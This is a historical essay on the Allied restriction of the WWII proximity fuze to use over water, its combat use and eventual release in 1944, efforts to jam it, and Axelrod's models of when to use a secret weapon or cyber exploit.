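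The remaining secret was the frequency. Anyone who knew it could try to jam the fuze without being able to build one.

### The first year at sea

Commander William Parsons, the naval officer attached to the project, told Porter that every month of delay was equivalent to losing a cruiser, and that each day of delay meant 150 more deaths. The second figure cannot be right, because it comes to about 55,000 deaths a year, more than the US Navy lost in battle in the whole war. Still, it suggests how strongly the Navy's planners wanted the fuze in use.

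By mid-November 1942 the ammunition depot at Mare Island in California had 5,000 shells fitted with the fuze. Parsons and three scientists from the laboratory went with them to the South Pacific. The Navy had commissioned the scientists as lieutenants to teach the crews. One was Dilley, who wrote the 1950 report. The shells went to the carriers *Enterprise* and *Saratoga* and the cruiser *Helena*.

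On 5 January 1943, four Japanese dive bombers attacked a group of cruisers near Guadalcanal. According to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, a bomb hit the New Zealand cruiser *Achilles* and killed 13 men. *Helena*'s after guns fired at one of the bombers as it flew away. American fire had rarely been dangerous at that distance, and the pilot did not try to dodge. The second salvo shot the bomber down. Porter credits *Helena* with two aircraft that day, but the other accounts give one.

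The best evidence of the fuze's value comes from 1943, when American ships fired 36,370 rounds of 5-inch anti-aircraft ammunition. About 9,100 of these, a quarter of the total, had proximity fuzes, and the Navy credited them with 51 per cent of the aircraft the guns shot down. Each was therefore about three times as effective as a shell with a time fuze.

This figure is probably roughly right, but it is not precise. When a ship fired both kinds of shell at an aircraft, nobody could be sure which had destroyed it. The first fuzes also went to ships that the Navy expected to see action, and these may have had better radar or more practised crews. Dilley's report also gives a ratio of about three to one, and Rowland and Boyd say that later improvements raised it to about four to one. A member of Section T estimated that the fuze had destroyed 278 aircraft in the Pacific where time fuzes would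 have destroyed 46, a ratio of six to one. The Navy's lower figure is safer because he was assessing a fuze he had helped develop.

### Where the Allies would not fire it

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British war effort, forbade using the fuze where the enemy might recover one. Later accounts paraphrase the order with small but important differences.

Howeth says the proximity fuze was banned anywhere the enemy might recover a dud or live ammunition, which ruled out using it to bombard enemy shores. Dilley says the ban applied where a dud might fall on enemy territory. Johns Hopkins APL says it applied wherever a dud might be recovered on the ground, and Rowland and Boyd say that for two years the fuze was used only over water. Dilley's version would have allowed anti-aircraft guns to fire the fuze over London, but the others probably would not have, and the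 guns did not do so before the flying-bomb attacks of 1944. NavWeaps explains that a spy in Britain might have picked up a dud and sent it to Germany.

The date of the order is also uncertain. Johns Hopkins APL links the fear of capture to a priority list drawn up in the spring of 1941, which put the US Navy first, followed by the British Navy, the US Army and the British Army. But the American Joint Chiefs, whose views the list supposedly reflected, did not exist until early 1942, and neither did the Combined Chiefs. The Navy probably came first because it had asked for the fuze, was supporting the work, and had the smallest shell that could hold the first battery, the 5-inch. The order must date from between early 1942 and that November, when it already governed where the first shells went.

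A rule about duds had to be strict because there would be so many of them. Even after the war, only 70 to 80 per cent of new fuzes worked properly. Some of the failures burst early and left only fragments, but if a third of the failures fell unexploded, every thousand shells fired over land would have left 70 to 100 duds on the ground. Section T designed some fuzes to blow up the shell after it had passed its target, partly to keep duds from the enemy. The first British naval fuze was supposed to do the same, but the designers dropped the feature because its clock took too long to develop.

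### A copy aimed at Allied bombers

The Allied chiefs worried that the Germans would copy the fuze and use it against Allied aircraft. This would be much more dangerous than their copying Window, which could help only the few German bombers left in the west. A copied fuze would help the German anti-aircraft guns, and the Allies were sending hundreds of bombers over those guns at a time.

Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft in the Ruhr campaign, and the Air Staff attributed about 30 per cent of losses to guns, which would be roughly 260 aircraft. If a copied fuze had made those guns three times as effective, they would have shot down about 520 more, raising the loss rate from 4.7 to about 7.5 per cent, well above the 5 per cent that the RAF considered unsustainable. Those 520 bombers are also more than the 400 or so that Britain probably lost because of the entire delay in using Window.

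This calculation is close to a worst case. It assumes that Germany could have supplied the fuze to all its heavy guns, and that a ratio measured on ships defending themselves would hold for guns firing at bombers several miles up in the dark. A proximity fuze corrects errors in the timing of the burst but not in the direction of the gun, and after July 1943 Window made the Würzburg radar much worse at giving that direction. Even a third of the estimated effect, however, would have meant the loss of more than 170 RAF bombers in a little over four months.

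Kevin Allen, in an article for the popular website Warfare History Network, says that the leaders of the US Army Air Forces pressed this argument hardest. Their commander, Henry "Hap" Arnold, feared that the enemy would inevitably obtain the fuze and use it against American aircraft. Allen says that this concern led to the Combined Chiefs' order, and that the Air Forces' insistence kept the order in place into 1944.

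The naval and laboratory histories do not mention the Air Forces' part, and Allen gives no references, but the claim is plausible. Arnold sat on both the Joint and the Combined Chiefs, and his crews were flying over Germany by day, when gunners could see them. The Air Forces stood to lose more than any other service if Germany copied the fuze, and they gained little from shells that defended ships. Douglas had objected to Window for a similar reason while at Fighter Command, but his objection grew weaker as the war went on, while Arnold's grew stronger because the number of Allied bombers kept rising.

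### A jammer, and the limits of the rule

The chiefs also feared that Germany would find a way to jam the fuze. The fuze reacted to a beat of a few hundred cycles a second, whether an aircraft or a transmitter on the ground produced it. If the transmitter's frequency differed from the fuze's by that amount, the shell would burst early. Individual fuzes varied in frequency, but a transmitter that swept through the whole range would come close to each fuze's frequency in turn.

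This fear was technically sound. Dilley's report still describes the fuzes as more vulnerable to countermeasures than they should be, though no enemy had yet exploited the weakness. But successful jamming would have done less harm than a German copy. Jamming would have sent Allied gunners back to time fuzes and roughly their position in 1942, while a copy would have put Allied bombers in greater danger than before.

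The over-water rule gave only partial protection against jamming. Even if it kept duds out of German hands, a German listening station on the coast might still pick up the fuze's transmissions, though they were weak and lasted only seconds. Because of this risk, the planners held the fuze back from the Atlantic and the Mediterranean for about six months after it was ready for the Pacific. They thought Germany was more likely than Japan to have good receivers and direction-finding equipment monitoring the sea. The delay also let them correct faults and learn from the Pacific before risking the fuze near Germany.

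### Sicily, Tarawa and the Pacific islands

The first serious test of the rule came in July 1943, when American ships used the fuze against German and Italian aircraft during the landings in Sicily. The ships fired over water, but close enough to the coast for shells to reach the shore; the fuzes in the January 1942 trial had flown five miles. According to Allen, a dud landed on Sicily and headquarters sent a special patrol to retrieve it, but he does not say whether the patrol found it.

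Allen is the only source for this story, so it needs some caution. If it is true, the commanders accepted a risk that a strict reading of the order would have forbidden, and then tried to limit it. That was probably sensible, because the invasion fleet needed protection from air attack. The Allies also soon controlled the ground where any duds had landed, which made a dud there much less dangerous than one near Berlin.

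NavWeaps describes a clearer breach. It says that two American destroyers fired proximity-fuzed shells at Japanese positions on Tarawa in the central Pacific on 20 November 1943, and that the bursts killed many defenders in their trenches, including the Japanese commander. This conflicts with Howeth's statement that the ban prevented such bombardments. The 5-inch gun could also produce air bursts with time fuzes, so the story may credit the wrong fuze. Or the destroyers may have used whatever anti-aircraft shells they had to hand. Better evidence is needed before treating Tarawa as an authorised exception.

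Land-based guns in the South Pacific also seem to have used the fuze during 1944, before its general release. An exception there would have made sense, because the rule was meant to keep the fuze from an enemy who could exploit it. The Allies thought Japan less able than Germany to do so, and an isolated Japanese garrison could not even send a recovered dud home. Japan would also have found it hard to get one to Germany, since almost the only route left was a long submarine voyage.

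### When the rule began to cost something

For most of 1943 the rule did little to hamper the Allied armies, because they had almost no fuzes to fire. The first model was too big for most army shells and too complicated to make in the numbers armies would need. A smaller one, the Mark 45, went into production in September 1943, at first for the US Army's 90-millimetre anti-aircraft gun. By December the factories had made 126,000 fuzes for the Army and 1,164,000 for the Navy. These are the laboratory's figures; Rowland and Boyd give a higher total of almost two million.

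From then on the rule forced the Army to store the fuzes it received, though it had asked for a million as early as September 1942. At Anzio in early 1944, where German bombers were attacking a crowded beachhead, the fuze should have helped the Army's guns ashore much as it had helped the ships. But the rule was meant for places like Anzio, where duds would have landed within a few miles of the German lines and the Germans might have overrun the beachhead and captured unused shells.

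Unlike foil, the fuzes also deteriorated in storage. The original dry batteries lasted about a year in good conditions and as little as three months in the South Pacific. The later battery, with its liquid sealed in glass, solved that problem, but damp still damaged other parts of the circuit. The Army would therefore have to keep replacing fuzes in a stockpile held for a surprise attack.

The Army also wanted to use the fuze against ground troops, which Section T had hardly considered at first. A shell falling towards the ground picks up a reflection from the earth as it would from an aircraft, so it bursts in the air and throws fragments down on the men below. In trials at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, shells burst 50 to 100 feet up and hit pine boards placed in shallow holes to represent soldiers in foxholes. About 80 per cent of the fuzes worked when the Army showed them to General Lesley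 McNair in 1944. When a colonel remarked that the developers were trying to make them more reliable still, McNair, according to Porter, asked whether they wanted "all this and Heaven too". But shells fired at German troops would leave duds behind German lines, so this was the use that the rule most clearly forbade.

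## June 1944 to 1945: the fuze is released over land and captured

The Combined Chiefs relaxed the over-water rule in stages during 1944, starting with the defence of England. In the autumn of 1943 Allied intelligence learned that Germany was preparing to launch the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a ton of explosive, against London and the ports of southern England from which the invasion of France was due to start.

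Baxter explains in *Scientists Against Time* (1968), an official history of American wartime research, that Section T had time to prepare for the V-1. One of its members came back from London with details of the weapon six months before Germany launched any at England. His colleagues built a full-sized model and hung it between two towers near Albuquerque, New Mexico. They found that it would set off the fuze and learned which type worked best against it. The chiefs then relaxed their order, and the first fuzes reached England about three months before the first V-1 did.

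According to Howeth, the chiefs agreed reluctantly, and only after the attacks had begun on the night of 12 June 1944 and fighters had failed to stop them. Perhaps the chiefs allowed the fuzes into England in the spring as a precaution and gave permission to fire them in the summer.

In the first month the guns played only a small part. In the second week of July General Pile's command moved many of them to the Channel coast, including British 3.7-inch guns and five American battalions with 90-millimetre guns. Baxter explains that duds and early bursts would not endanger civilians there, and Howeth notes that the guns could fire over water. The move also left the fighters free to hunt inland. It let the chiefs help defend London while in effect keeping their rule, since most of the duds sank.

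Over the campaign, the proportion of V-1 flying bombs that the coastal guns destroyed rose from 17 to 74 per cent, and on one day it reached 82 per cent. On the last day of heavy attacks, radar detected 104 V-1s, of which 16 fell short of the coast. Of the 88 that reached the coast, the guns shot down 68 (77 per cent), fighters shot down 14, barrage balloons stopped two and four reached London.

### Fuze, radar and predictor

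Besides the fuze, the guns on the coast had the SCR-584, a new American radar that followed a target automatically, and the M-9, a new electrical predictor.

Price cites figures from Basil Collier's official history of Britain's air defence as evidence of what the proximity fuze could do. With it, the guns needed an average of 156 shells to bring down a V-1, against about 2,800 with clockwork fuzes, an eighteenfold improvement. But the US Navy had found its proximity-fuzed shells only three or four times as effective as its time-fuzed ones. If the fuze did about as well on the Channel coast, other factors must together have improved the shooting a further four and a half to six times.

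That is plausible. A V-1 flew straight and at a steady speed, as a predictor assumes a target will, so good radar and a good predictor helped more against it than against a pilot who could turn. The crews also got better with practice. According to Baxter, the guns succeeded against 24, 46, 67 and 79 per cent of the targets they engaged in the last four weeks of the eighty-day attack. By his dating, the first of those weeks began about three weeks after the guns moved to the coast, so much of the later rise must have come from practice and a growing supply of fuzes. Howeth's less precise dating puts the 24 per cent in the first week of the attacks, when the guns were still inland, which would make the new equipment seem more effective.

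No calculation can divide the credit exactly, because each device made the others more useful. The fuze helps most when the gun is already aimed accurately. Baxter considers the credit indivisible for this reason. Still, attributing the entire fall from 2,800 shells to 156 to the fuze probably overstates its effect several times over.

Gunners who did not know about the fuze were baffled by its success. Allen tells of a Home Guard battery that had fired thousands of rounds with little result, then watched an American gun shoot down four flying bombs with eight shells. The American commander told them his men were crack shots from Tennessee. Two shells per bomb is nearly eighty times better than the average, so the story describes an exceptional result.

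### Antwerp and the decision of October 1944

The chiefs also released the fuze to defend Cherbourg and the Allies' artificial harbours off the Normandy beaches, but the German air attacks they expected there never came. The chiefs still refused to let the armies use it generally on land, where duds might reveal the secret.

General Ben Lear, who headed the US Army Ground Forces, pressed hard for the fuze's release. By this time aircraft to shoot at were becoming scarce, and the Army wanted the fuze mainly for its howitzers. Tests on targets in trenches suggested that it could make long-range howitzer fire ten times as effective against troops. A time fuze could also burst a shell in the air, but the gunner had to judge the time to a small fraction of a second and needed an observer to correct the bursts. The proximity fuze burst the shell at the same height above the ground over hills and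 valleys, and worked just as well in fog or darkness.

The refusal became harder to maintain after the Allies overran the V-1 launching sites in northern France and the Germans turned the weapon on Antwerp, the Belgian port on which the Allied armies depended for supplies. Howeth says that the damage threatened to close the port while the Allies were moving their guns to defend it. Antwerp lies well inland, so duds would now fall on land. The Allies held that land, but a dud there would be much easier to find than one at the bottom of the Channel.

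On 25 October 1944 the Combined Chiefs agreed to release the fuze for general use, at a date to be settled later. Howeth attributes the decision to the need to defend Antwerp, while Baxter gives more weight to the needs of the ground forces. The guns around Antwerp were the first to benefit, and Allen credits them with shooting down more than 2,000 flying bombs by the end of the war.

| When | Permitted use | Where duds would fall |
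|---|---|---|
| From January 1943 | Ships firing at aircraft | The sea |
| Summer 1944 | Guns on the English coast firing at V-1s | Mostly the sea |
| Summer 1944 | Defence of Cherbourg and the Normandy harbours | The sea, or land the Allies held |
| Autumn 1944 | Defence of Antwerp | Land the Allies held |
| December 1944 | Artillery firing at German troops | Land the Germans held |

Before the decision, according to Baxter, planners had carefully estimated the shortest time in which Germany or Japan could copy the fuze, but he does not give the estimates. If Germany had needed a year to copy a dud recovered in late October 1944, it would not have had its own fuzes in service until the autumn of 1945. The chiefs could have thought this would be too late to matter without being very optimistic about the war.

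Price describes a case that suggests how slow copying could be. In January 1944 a submarine brought Japan drawings and parts of the German Würzburg radar, and the Japanese army planned to mass-produce its own version. When the war ended nineteen months later, Japanese firms had completed only one prototype. American bombing had crippled Japanese industry by then, and the army and navy were duplicating each other's work, so Germany would surely have copied the fuze faster. But the Japanese had the designers' own drawings, which Germany could not have obtained by recovering a dud.

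The release also needed the consent of Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy. His ships depended on the fuze, and that same month Japanese pilots began organised suicide attacks on them. If Germany found a way to jam or copy the fuze and told Japan, the fleet would suffer. Baxter mentions no reluctance on King's part and praises him for being ready to expose one of the Navy's best-kept secrets to help the armies. But Baxter was writing an official history just after the war, and had little reason to report a quarrel if there was one.

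### The first shells in the Ardennes

Baxter says that general use of the fuze was to begin on 24 or 25 December. On 16 December the Germans attacked through the Ardennes forest in Belgium and Luxembourg, starting the Battle of the Bulge, and the chiefs brought the date forward to the 16th. By his account, anti-aircraft guns fired the fuze at German aircraft that day, and howitzers first fired it at troops two days later.

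Allen instead says that General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, did not ask for clearance until 19 December, and that the last restrictions ended two days later. On the first morning of the German offensive, troops attacked some lightly armed American cavalry near Monschau. Colonel Oscar Axelson ordered his artillery group to use the new shells without waiting for permission, and the attack collapsed. (Allen calls him George, which a grandchild corrects in a comment on the article.)

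If the chiefs chose 16 December in response to the German attack, they must have done so after it began. Baxter's date may therefore describe a permission they gave a few days later and backdated to the start of the battle.

Hugh Cole is more cautious about the first day in the US Army's official history, which the Sons of Liberty Museum reproduces as *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*. Two artillery battalions in the American VIII Corps had some of the shells, but as far as Cole could determine they fired none. Monschau was outside that corps's sector, so Axelson's story could still be true.

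Some American gunners may have fired the fuze even earlier. Ross, a veteran of an engineer battalion, believes he saw it in use several weeks before the Battle of the Bulge (*Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge*, 2013). Cole does say that a very few battalions had fired it by 16 December. These firings may have been demonstrations, and Ross may have seen one.

### Did the fuze stop the German advance?

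General George Patton, whose army attacked the southern side of the German advance, did the most to publicise the fuze. On 29 December he wrote to the Army's head of ordnance that his guns had caught a German battalion crossing the river Sauer and killed 702 men "by actual count". He later said the "funny fuze" had won the battle. Vannevar Bush, who headed the American research effort, wrote in 1949 that the fuze might well have saved the Belgian city of Liège. Baxter quotes observers who thought it had helped materially to halt the Germans.

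Cole calls such claims "grossly exaggerated". In December the Allies had about 210,000 rounds with the fuze on the Continent, most of them for anti-aircraft guns. The artillery used the fuze only a few times before the Allied counterattack of 3 January, usually at night or in bad weather. Cole relies on a detailed 1950 study by the Army historian Royce Thompson. The figure of 200,000 shells fired during the battle, given in popular accounts, probably comes from the size of the stock.

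The dates support Cole. The German advance reached its furthest point on 25 December, the tenth day of the offensive. Patton's memoir, which Ross quotes, puts the slaughter on the Sauer on the night of the 25th, near Echternach, at the southern edge of the battlefield. The slaughter cannot have stopped an advance that had already reached its limit some sixty miles away. Cole also thinks the offensive never came close to succeeding, with or without the fuze.

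The local successes are easier to believe. At Malmedy, according to Allen, the airbursts so unnerved the attacking troops that some ran towards the American guns shouting their surrender. German soldiers had reason to feel safe from airbursts in fog or darkness, and prisoners repeatedly described the new shells as demoralising. It is hard to accept an estimate, which Allen repeats, that the fuze had killed as many as 2,000 Germans by 23 December, because so few battalions had fired it and, as Cole points out, there are no German records of how the men died.

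### A captured dump and a weakness already known

During their advance the Germans overran an American ammunition dump holding thousands of the new shells. In *Proximity Fuse Jamming*, Salisbury, the Harvard engineer who had dropped foil near Boston in 1942, puts the number at 20,000, which would be about a tenth of the stock on the Continent. For two years the rule had kept even single duds out of German hands, and now the Germans had enough unfired shells for a laboratory to run its own firing tests, as Section T had.

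Army Air Forces headquarters was badly alarmed, because General Arnold had feared this from the start. According to Invention & Technology, he and some of his generals had advised against developing the fuze at all. Headquarters asked the Aircraft Radio Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio whether a jammer could protect Allied bombers from a German copy.

Jack Bowers, an engineer there, told Price that he and his colleagues had worked on radio countermeasures for a long time without hearing of the fuze. When they asked why nobody had built a jammer for it, they were told that the agency that developed the fuze had tested it and concluded that nobody could jam it. The engineers then built a jammer in two weeks.

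The engineers started from the APT-4, a powerful transmitter that the Harvard laboratory had designed for use against the Würzburg. All the fuzes worked between about 180 and 220 megahertz because the body of the shell served as part of the aerial. The engineers added a motor that swept the transmitter's frequency up and down this range, so that it would set off each shell early.

They then put modified transmitters into a B-17 bomber and had a battery of 90-millimetre guns at Eglin Field in Florida fire at it. The shells had to carry high explosive, because the fuze was too long to fit into a shell with a harmless smoke charge. For safety the gunners aimed slightly to one side, at first by 1.7 degrees and later by less than half that. Ingwald Haugen, who operated one of the jammers, told Price that at a range of 20,000 feet the smaller angle would still keep the bursts at least 240 feet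 away if the jamming failed.

Over about three months the guns fired about 1,600 shells, one at a time. Haugen could hear each fuze transmitting as it came up, and the pilots watched most of the shells burst well below them. Occasionally the jammer took too long to reach the right frequency, and a shell burst close to their height. The trial showed that jamming could greatly reduce the effect of the fuze. But the jammer took two weeks to build and three months to test, so work that began after the capture in late December would have run into April 1945, and Germany surrendered in May. If the Germans had been able to copy the fuze quickly, the bombers would have gone most of those months without protection.

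Salisbury had already built a jammer for the fuze years before, probably in 1942, since he dates the request for it to about ten days after he joined the Harvard laboratory. Bush and Alfred Loomis, another senior scientist in the research effort, told him that Merle Tuve, the head of Section T, was assuring the military that nobody could interfere with his fuzes. Bush and Loomis doubted this, and wanted to know of any weakness before an enemy did. But they also feared that the services would never use a fuze they thought could be jammed, so they told Salisbury to report only to them and to keep his work secret from everyone in the Army and Navy.

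Tuve reluctantly agreed to a test at a fort in North Carolina. His team fired shells almost straight up from a worn-out gun, and on the way down each gave a puff of smoke some 30 to 40 feet above the ground. When Salisbury turned on his transmitter, the next few went off at about 4,000 feet. Tuve suggested they had come from a bad batch. Salisbury switched the transmitter off, and the shells again burst at about 30 feet. Tuve still would not accept the result and said he would report some defective samples. Salisbury sent in his own report and heard no more until the Germans captured the dump and a rush began to build 200 of his jammers.

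This is one man's recollection, and it reflects well on him. He may also be claiming some of the credit for the Wright Field jammer, since both designs used a motor to vary the frequency and Price does not mention his. But his story would explain the odd answer Bowers received. If Tuve attributed the North Carolina test results to a few faulty shells, the official record would have shown that Section T had tried jamming and that the fuze had passed.

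### How the secrecy may have prolonged the rule

Bush and Loomis hid the weakness to make sure the services would use the fuze. This may have helped the Navy. The Combined Chiefs already feared jamming, and proof that a single engineer could jam the fuze might have delayed the first shipment to the Pacific.

On land the secrecy probably had the opposite effect. The Army Air Forces opposed releasing the fuze because a German copy might destroy their bombers, and a jammer was the best available defence against one. A copy for Germany's 88-millimetre guns would have been fitted to a shell almost the same size as the American 90-millimetre one, so it would probably have used much the same frequencies. If Arnold had known in 1943 that a transmitter in a bomber could make such shells burst thousands of feet too low, he would have had less reason to insist on the rule. He could also have had the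 transmitters built and tested before any shells were lost, and the Eglin trial would have come a year or more earlier.

The weakness also mattered less to the Allies than to Germany. By 1944 the Allies had thousands of bombers to protect with jammers, while the Germans had few aircraft left to protect. German jammers on the ground might still have disrupted howitzer fire, but only near the jammers, and American gunners could have gone back to their old fuzes.

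In 1944 Bush was helping to bring the fuze into use on land, and after the chiefs' decision he went to Eisenhower's headquarters to discuss how to introduce it. If Salisbury is right, Bush also knew of a defence against a German copy. Neither Baxter nor Price suggests that he told the chiefs about it.

### What the Germans did with the shells

There is little evidence that German engineers ever examined the captured shells. Salisbury says they never realised what they had, because they believed no such fuze could survive being fired from a gun. Bush gives a similar explanation in his foreword to Baxter's book. According to Invention & Technology, the Germans collected fragments during the battle but could not piece them together before the war ended. Allen cites an American intelligence report that German commanders were offering a reward for an intact fuze.

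The Germans had little reason to offer a reward for the fuze if nobody had recognised it, and even less if their army already had 20,000 in a captured dump. Perhaps the troops under fire knew that the Americans had something new, while those who captured the dump saw only ordinary-looking ammunition. None of these accounts cites a German document, so the question remains open. Either way, the outcome was the same, because Germany was less than five months from surrender.

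The Germans worked on between 30 and 50 proximity fuze designs, so it is also too simple to say that they thought such a fuze impossible. At least five of the designs were acoustic, and others used radio or static electricity. The most advanced acoustic design, Rheinmetall-Borsig's Kranich ("crane"), had a diaphragm that responded to the pitch of aircraft engines and shook a thin metal reed, which closed a switch. The company intended it for guided missiles, but neither the fuze nor any of the missiles was ready in time.

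The Americans had also tried fuzes triggered by sound, but a group working on fuzes for bombs and rockets dropped the idea in April 1941 because a projectile in flight makes more noise at its own nose than a distant aircraft does. A few months later Section T gave up everything except the radio fuze for shells. German research never narrowed its options in this way. Bush blames research groups that hated one another more than the enemy, a hostile account of the poor organisation that Allard also found.

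With better organisation, Germany might have produced a working design, but probably not millions of fuzes. Towards the end of the war the fuze took up a quarter of the American electronics industry and three-quarters of the country's plastics-moulding capacity. Germany was short of radar engineers and under constant bombing, and could hardly have spared comparable resources.

Japan made a proximity fuze for bombs, although Bush says the Japanese never considered the idea. According to Invention & Technology, they used these fuzes only once and stored 12,000 for the expected invasion of their home islands.

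Julius Rosenberg stole a fuze for the Soviet Union while working for an American defence contractor. Restrictions on where the shells could be fired could not have prevented this.

### What the restriction cost the armies

In 1943 the rule did the armies little harm, because they had so few fuzes. The main exception was a fuze for the 4.5-inch rocket. Tests that year suggested that rockets with the fuze would cause about five times as many casualties among troops as rockets that burst on contact, but the Allied command feared that the Germans would capture the fuze and copy it.

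The Army gave up much more by withholding the fuze in 1944. American factories made 8.3 million radio proximity fuzes that year, and 61 per cent of them, about five million, were for the US Army. Allen says that the Army had effective shells for most of its guns but could not use them. The 210,000 rounds on the Continent in December amounted to about 4 per cent of the Army's share. Some of the rest had gone to England or the Pacific, or were still on the way, but a shortage of fuzes plainly did not keep them from the howitzers.

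Nobody has measured what the howitzers could have done with proximity fuzes. The tenfold gain in the tests applied to long-range fire at men in trenches. In daylight, with an observer, a good crew could already get airbursts from time fuzes, so the gain would have been smaller and mostly at night or in bad weather. German troops would also have learned to roof their trenches. But the fighting was so large that even a small gain would have mattered. In the first eighteen days of the Ardennes battle, the Americans alone had 41,315 casualties, including 4,138 known dead and nearly 17,000 missing.

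The chiefs had to weigh this against the danger to the bombers. The earlier estimate for the Ruhr campaign was that a German copy might have brought down 170 to 520 more RAF bombers, carrying some 1,200 to 3,600 men, in a little over four months. A copy in service in 1944 could have been disastrous, because the Allies were by then sending many more aircraft and, as Price notes, guns had replaced fighters as the main threat to the American heavy bombers.

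The danger depended on how long copying would take. If the Germans had captured a shell in Normandy in June 1944 and needed a year to copy it, their fuzes would have been ready in June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered. If they had needed only six months, Allied bombers would have faced the copies from December 1944 until the end of the war. In June 1944 the chiefs did not know when the war would end, and they had good reason to be careful while the invasion was still in doubt.

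By September that reason had weakened. The Allies had broken out of Normandy and reached the German border, and many of their commanders hoped to win before the winter was out. That hope strengthened the case for release, since the armies would benefit at once and the bombers would suffer only when Germany had a copy. The chiefs still took until late October to agree, and then planned to wait another two months. The restriction was therefore most doubtful in the autumn of 1944, when the armies were fighting entrenched troops in worsening weather, the conditions in which the fuze was most useful.

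The rule also left the artillery unprepared, a mistake the RAF had already made with Window. When the Germans attacked on 16 December, only a few battalions had any of the shells, and not many more had seen a demonstration. The Army presumably spent some of the two months after the October decision moving shells to the front and teaching gunners to use them. It could have done much of that over the summer, while the ban on firing was still in force.

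## From 1979: models of when to use a secret that use gives away

The Allies treated Window and the proximity fuze as separate problems, but such choices have a common structure. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, groups new weapons with spies, double agents and cracked codes, because using any of them to surprise an enemy risks revealing it. He built a simple model for deciding which occasions are important enough to justify that risk.

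A note in the paper mentions the best-known example, which may never have happened. Anthony Cave Brown claimed that the British let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry in November 1940 to avoid revealing that they were reading German ciphers. The historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this.

Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game. The results he lists fit a game in which each throw costs $3.50, and the player can either take $3 for every spot showing or throw again. Taking the first throw makes $7 on average. Holding out for a three or better raises this to $8.25. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because a six takes six throws on average, which cost $21, and pays only $18.

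The best policy in the game is to set a threshold and use the secret whenever the stakes reach it. Axelrod proved that this holds for his model of surprise too, though not for a broader class of models in which what happens next depends on the present situation. His model also assumes that the stakes do not depend on whether the owner uses the secret. This assumption fits a spy waiting for an important meeting better than it fits Window, because dropping foil could have brought German bombers back.

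Axelrod also warns that if an opponent saves his surprises for important occasions, his behaviour on ordinary days is a poor guide to what he can do. The absence of German foil over England in 1942 was therefore weak evidence that Germany had none.

### The model of 2014

Axelrod returned to the problem with Rumen Iliev in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), this time for computer attacks. The secret is a way into an enemy's computers, often through a zero-day, a software flaw the defenders do not yet know about. Axelrod and Iliev describe such a secret with two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that a secret left unused still works in the next period. Stealth, S, is the chance that a secret still works in the next period after its owner has used it.

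In each period the owner sees the current stakes, s, meaning what using the secret now would be worth. He does not know future stakes, but he knows how often large and small ones occur. He uses the secret if s is at least his threshold, T. G is the average gain on the occasions when he uses it, and w is the discount applied to a gain that arrives one period later. The value of owning the secret, V, is then

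V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first half of the right-hand side covers the occasions when he uses the secret, collects G and has probability S of keeping it secret. The second half covers the occasions when he holds it back, collects nothing and has probability P of keeping it secret.

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices at a given moment. Using the secret is worth s + wSV, and holding it is worth wPV. He should therefore use it when

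s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the secret now, which equals the drop in the chance of still having it next period multiplied by what it would then be worth. If using the secret does not make it more likely to fail, P equals S, the loss is zero, and he should use it at every opportunity.

### A worked example

Suppose that the stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that they reach the threshold is then 1 − T, and the average gain when they do is (1 + T)/2. Putting these into the equation for V and solving gives

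V = (1 − T²)/2 ÷ [1 − wP + (1 − T)w(P − S)]

At the best threshold the owner is indifferent between using the secret and holding it, so T = w(P − S)V. With w = 0.9, S = 0.1 and P = 0.9, substituting for V leaves

0.72T² − 1.82T + 0.72 = 0

which gives a threshold of about 0.49. If P falls to 0.5, the same steps give about 0.21.

| Persistence | Stealth | Threshold | Share of occasions that reach it |
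|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 90% |

A secret likely to expire anyway should be used sooner, since holding it back preserves less of its value. Chaff, which three countries invented independently, was this kind of secret. Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about the market in zero-days. When more people search for flaws, someone else will find yours sooner, so you have less reason to wait.

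The last row of the table helps explain the over-water rule. The fuze's stealth was high over the sea, where duds sank, and low over land. The figures of 0.1 and 0.85 are only illustrations, but they show how restricting a weapon to certain places can make it sensible to use it freely in them. A ship's gunners could fire the fuze at any aircraft that came near, while the armies waited for an occasion that justified exposing it.

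The owner of a secret has reason to wait when the stakes are occasionally very large. If the roll of a die sets the stakes at 1 to 6, with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.45, he should use the secret on a three or higher. If the six faces set the stakes at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, he should wait for a five or a six.

When the stakes never change, Axelrod and Iliev find that the owner should use the secret as soon as possible and for as long as possible. If he uses it every time, V is s ÷ (1 − wS), and the rule for using it reduces to wP ≤ 1, which is always true. This makes the model difficult to apply to Window, because Bomber Command attacked Germany month after month, and Window would have saved some of the crews on each raid. If the stakes were roughly constant, the model implies that Britain should have started using Window at once.

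The stakes did grow, since Bomber Command flew about twice as many sorties a month in the spring of 1943 as in late 1942. If Window had worked for only one period, waiting one period for twice the gain would have been worthwhile at any persistence above 0.56. But Window kept some of its effect after the surprise wore off, so waiting for a larger force gained little. The British waited because they feared what Germany would do with its own foil, a reason the model leaves out.

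### How well the model has stood up

Axelrod and Iliev try their model on four cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four zero-days at once, so it probably had low persistence. But its designers hid it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet was used early. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was crude and soon discovered. Axelrod and Iliev explain it by the high stakes Iran saw in responding quickly to Stuxnet. They suggest that China's routine computer espionage reflects either low persistence or high stealth against careless targets.

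In the remaining case, a government's choice was not the best one under the model. In September 2010 China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped them during a dispute with Japan over an arrested trawler captain. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in supplies from elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. China's hold on the market might have lasted for years if China had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute.

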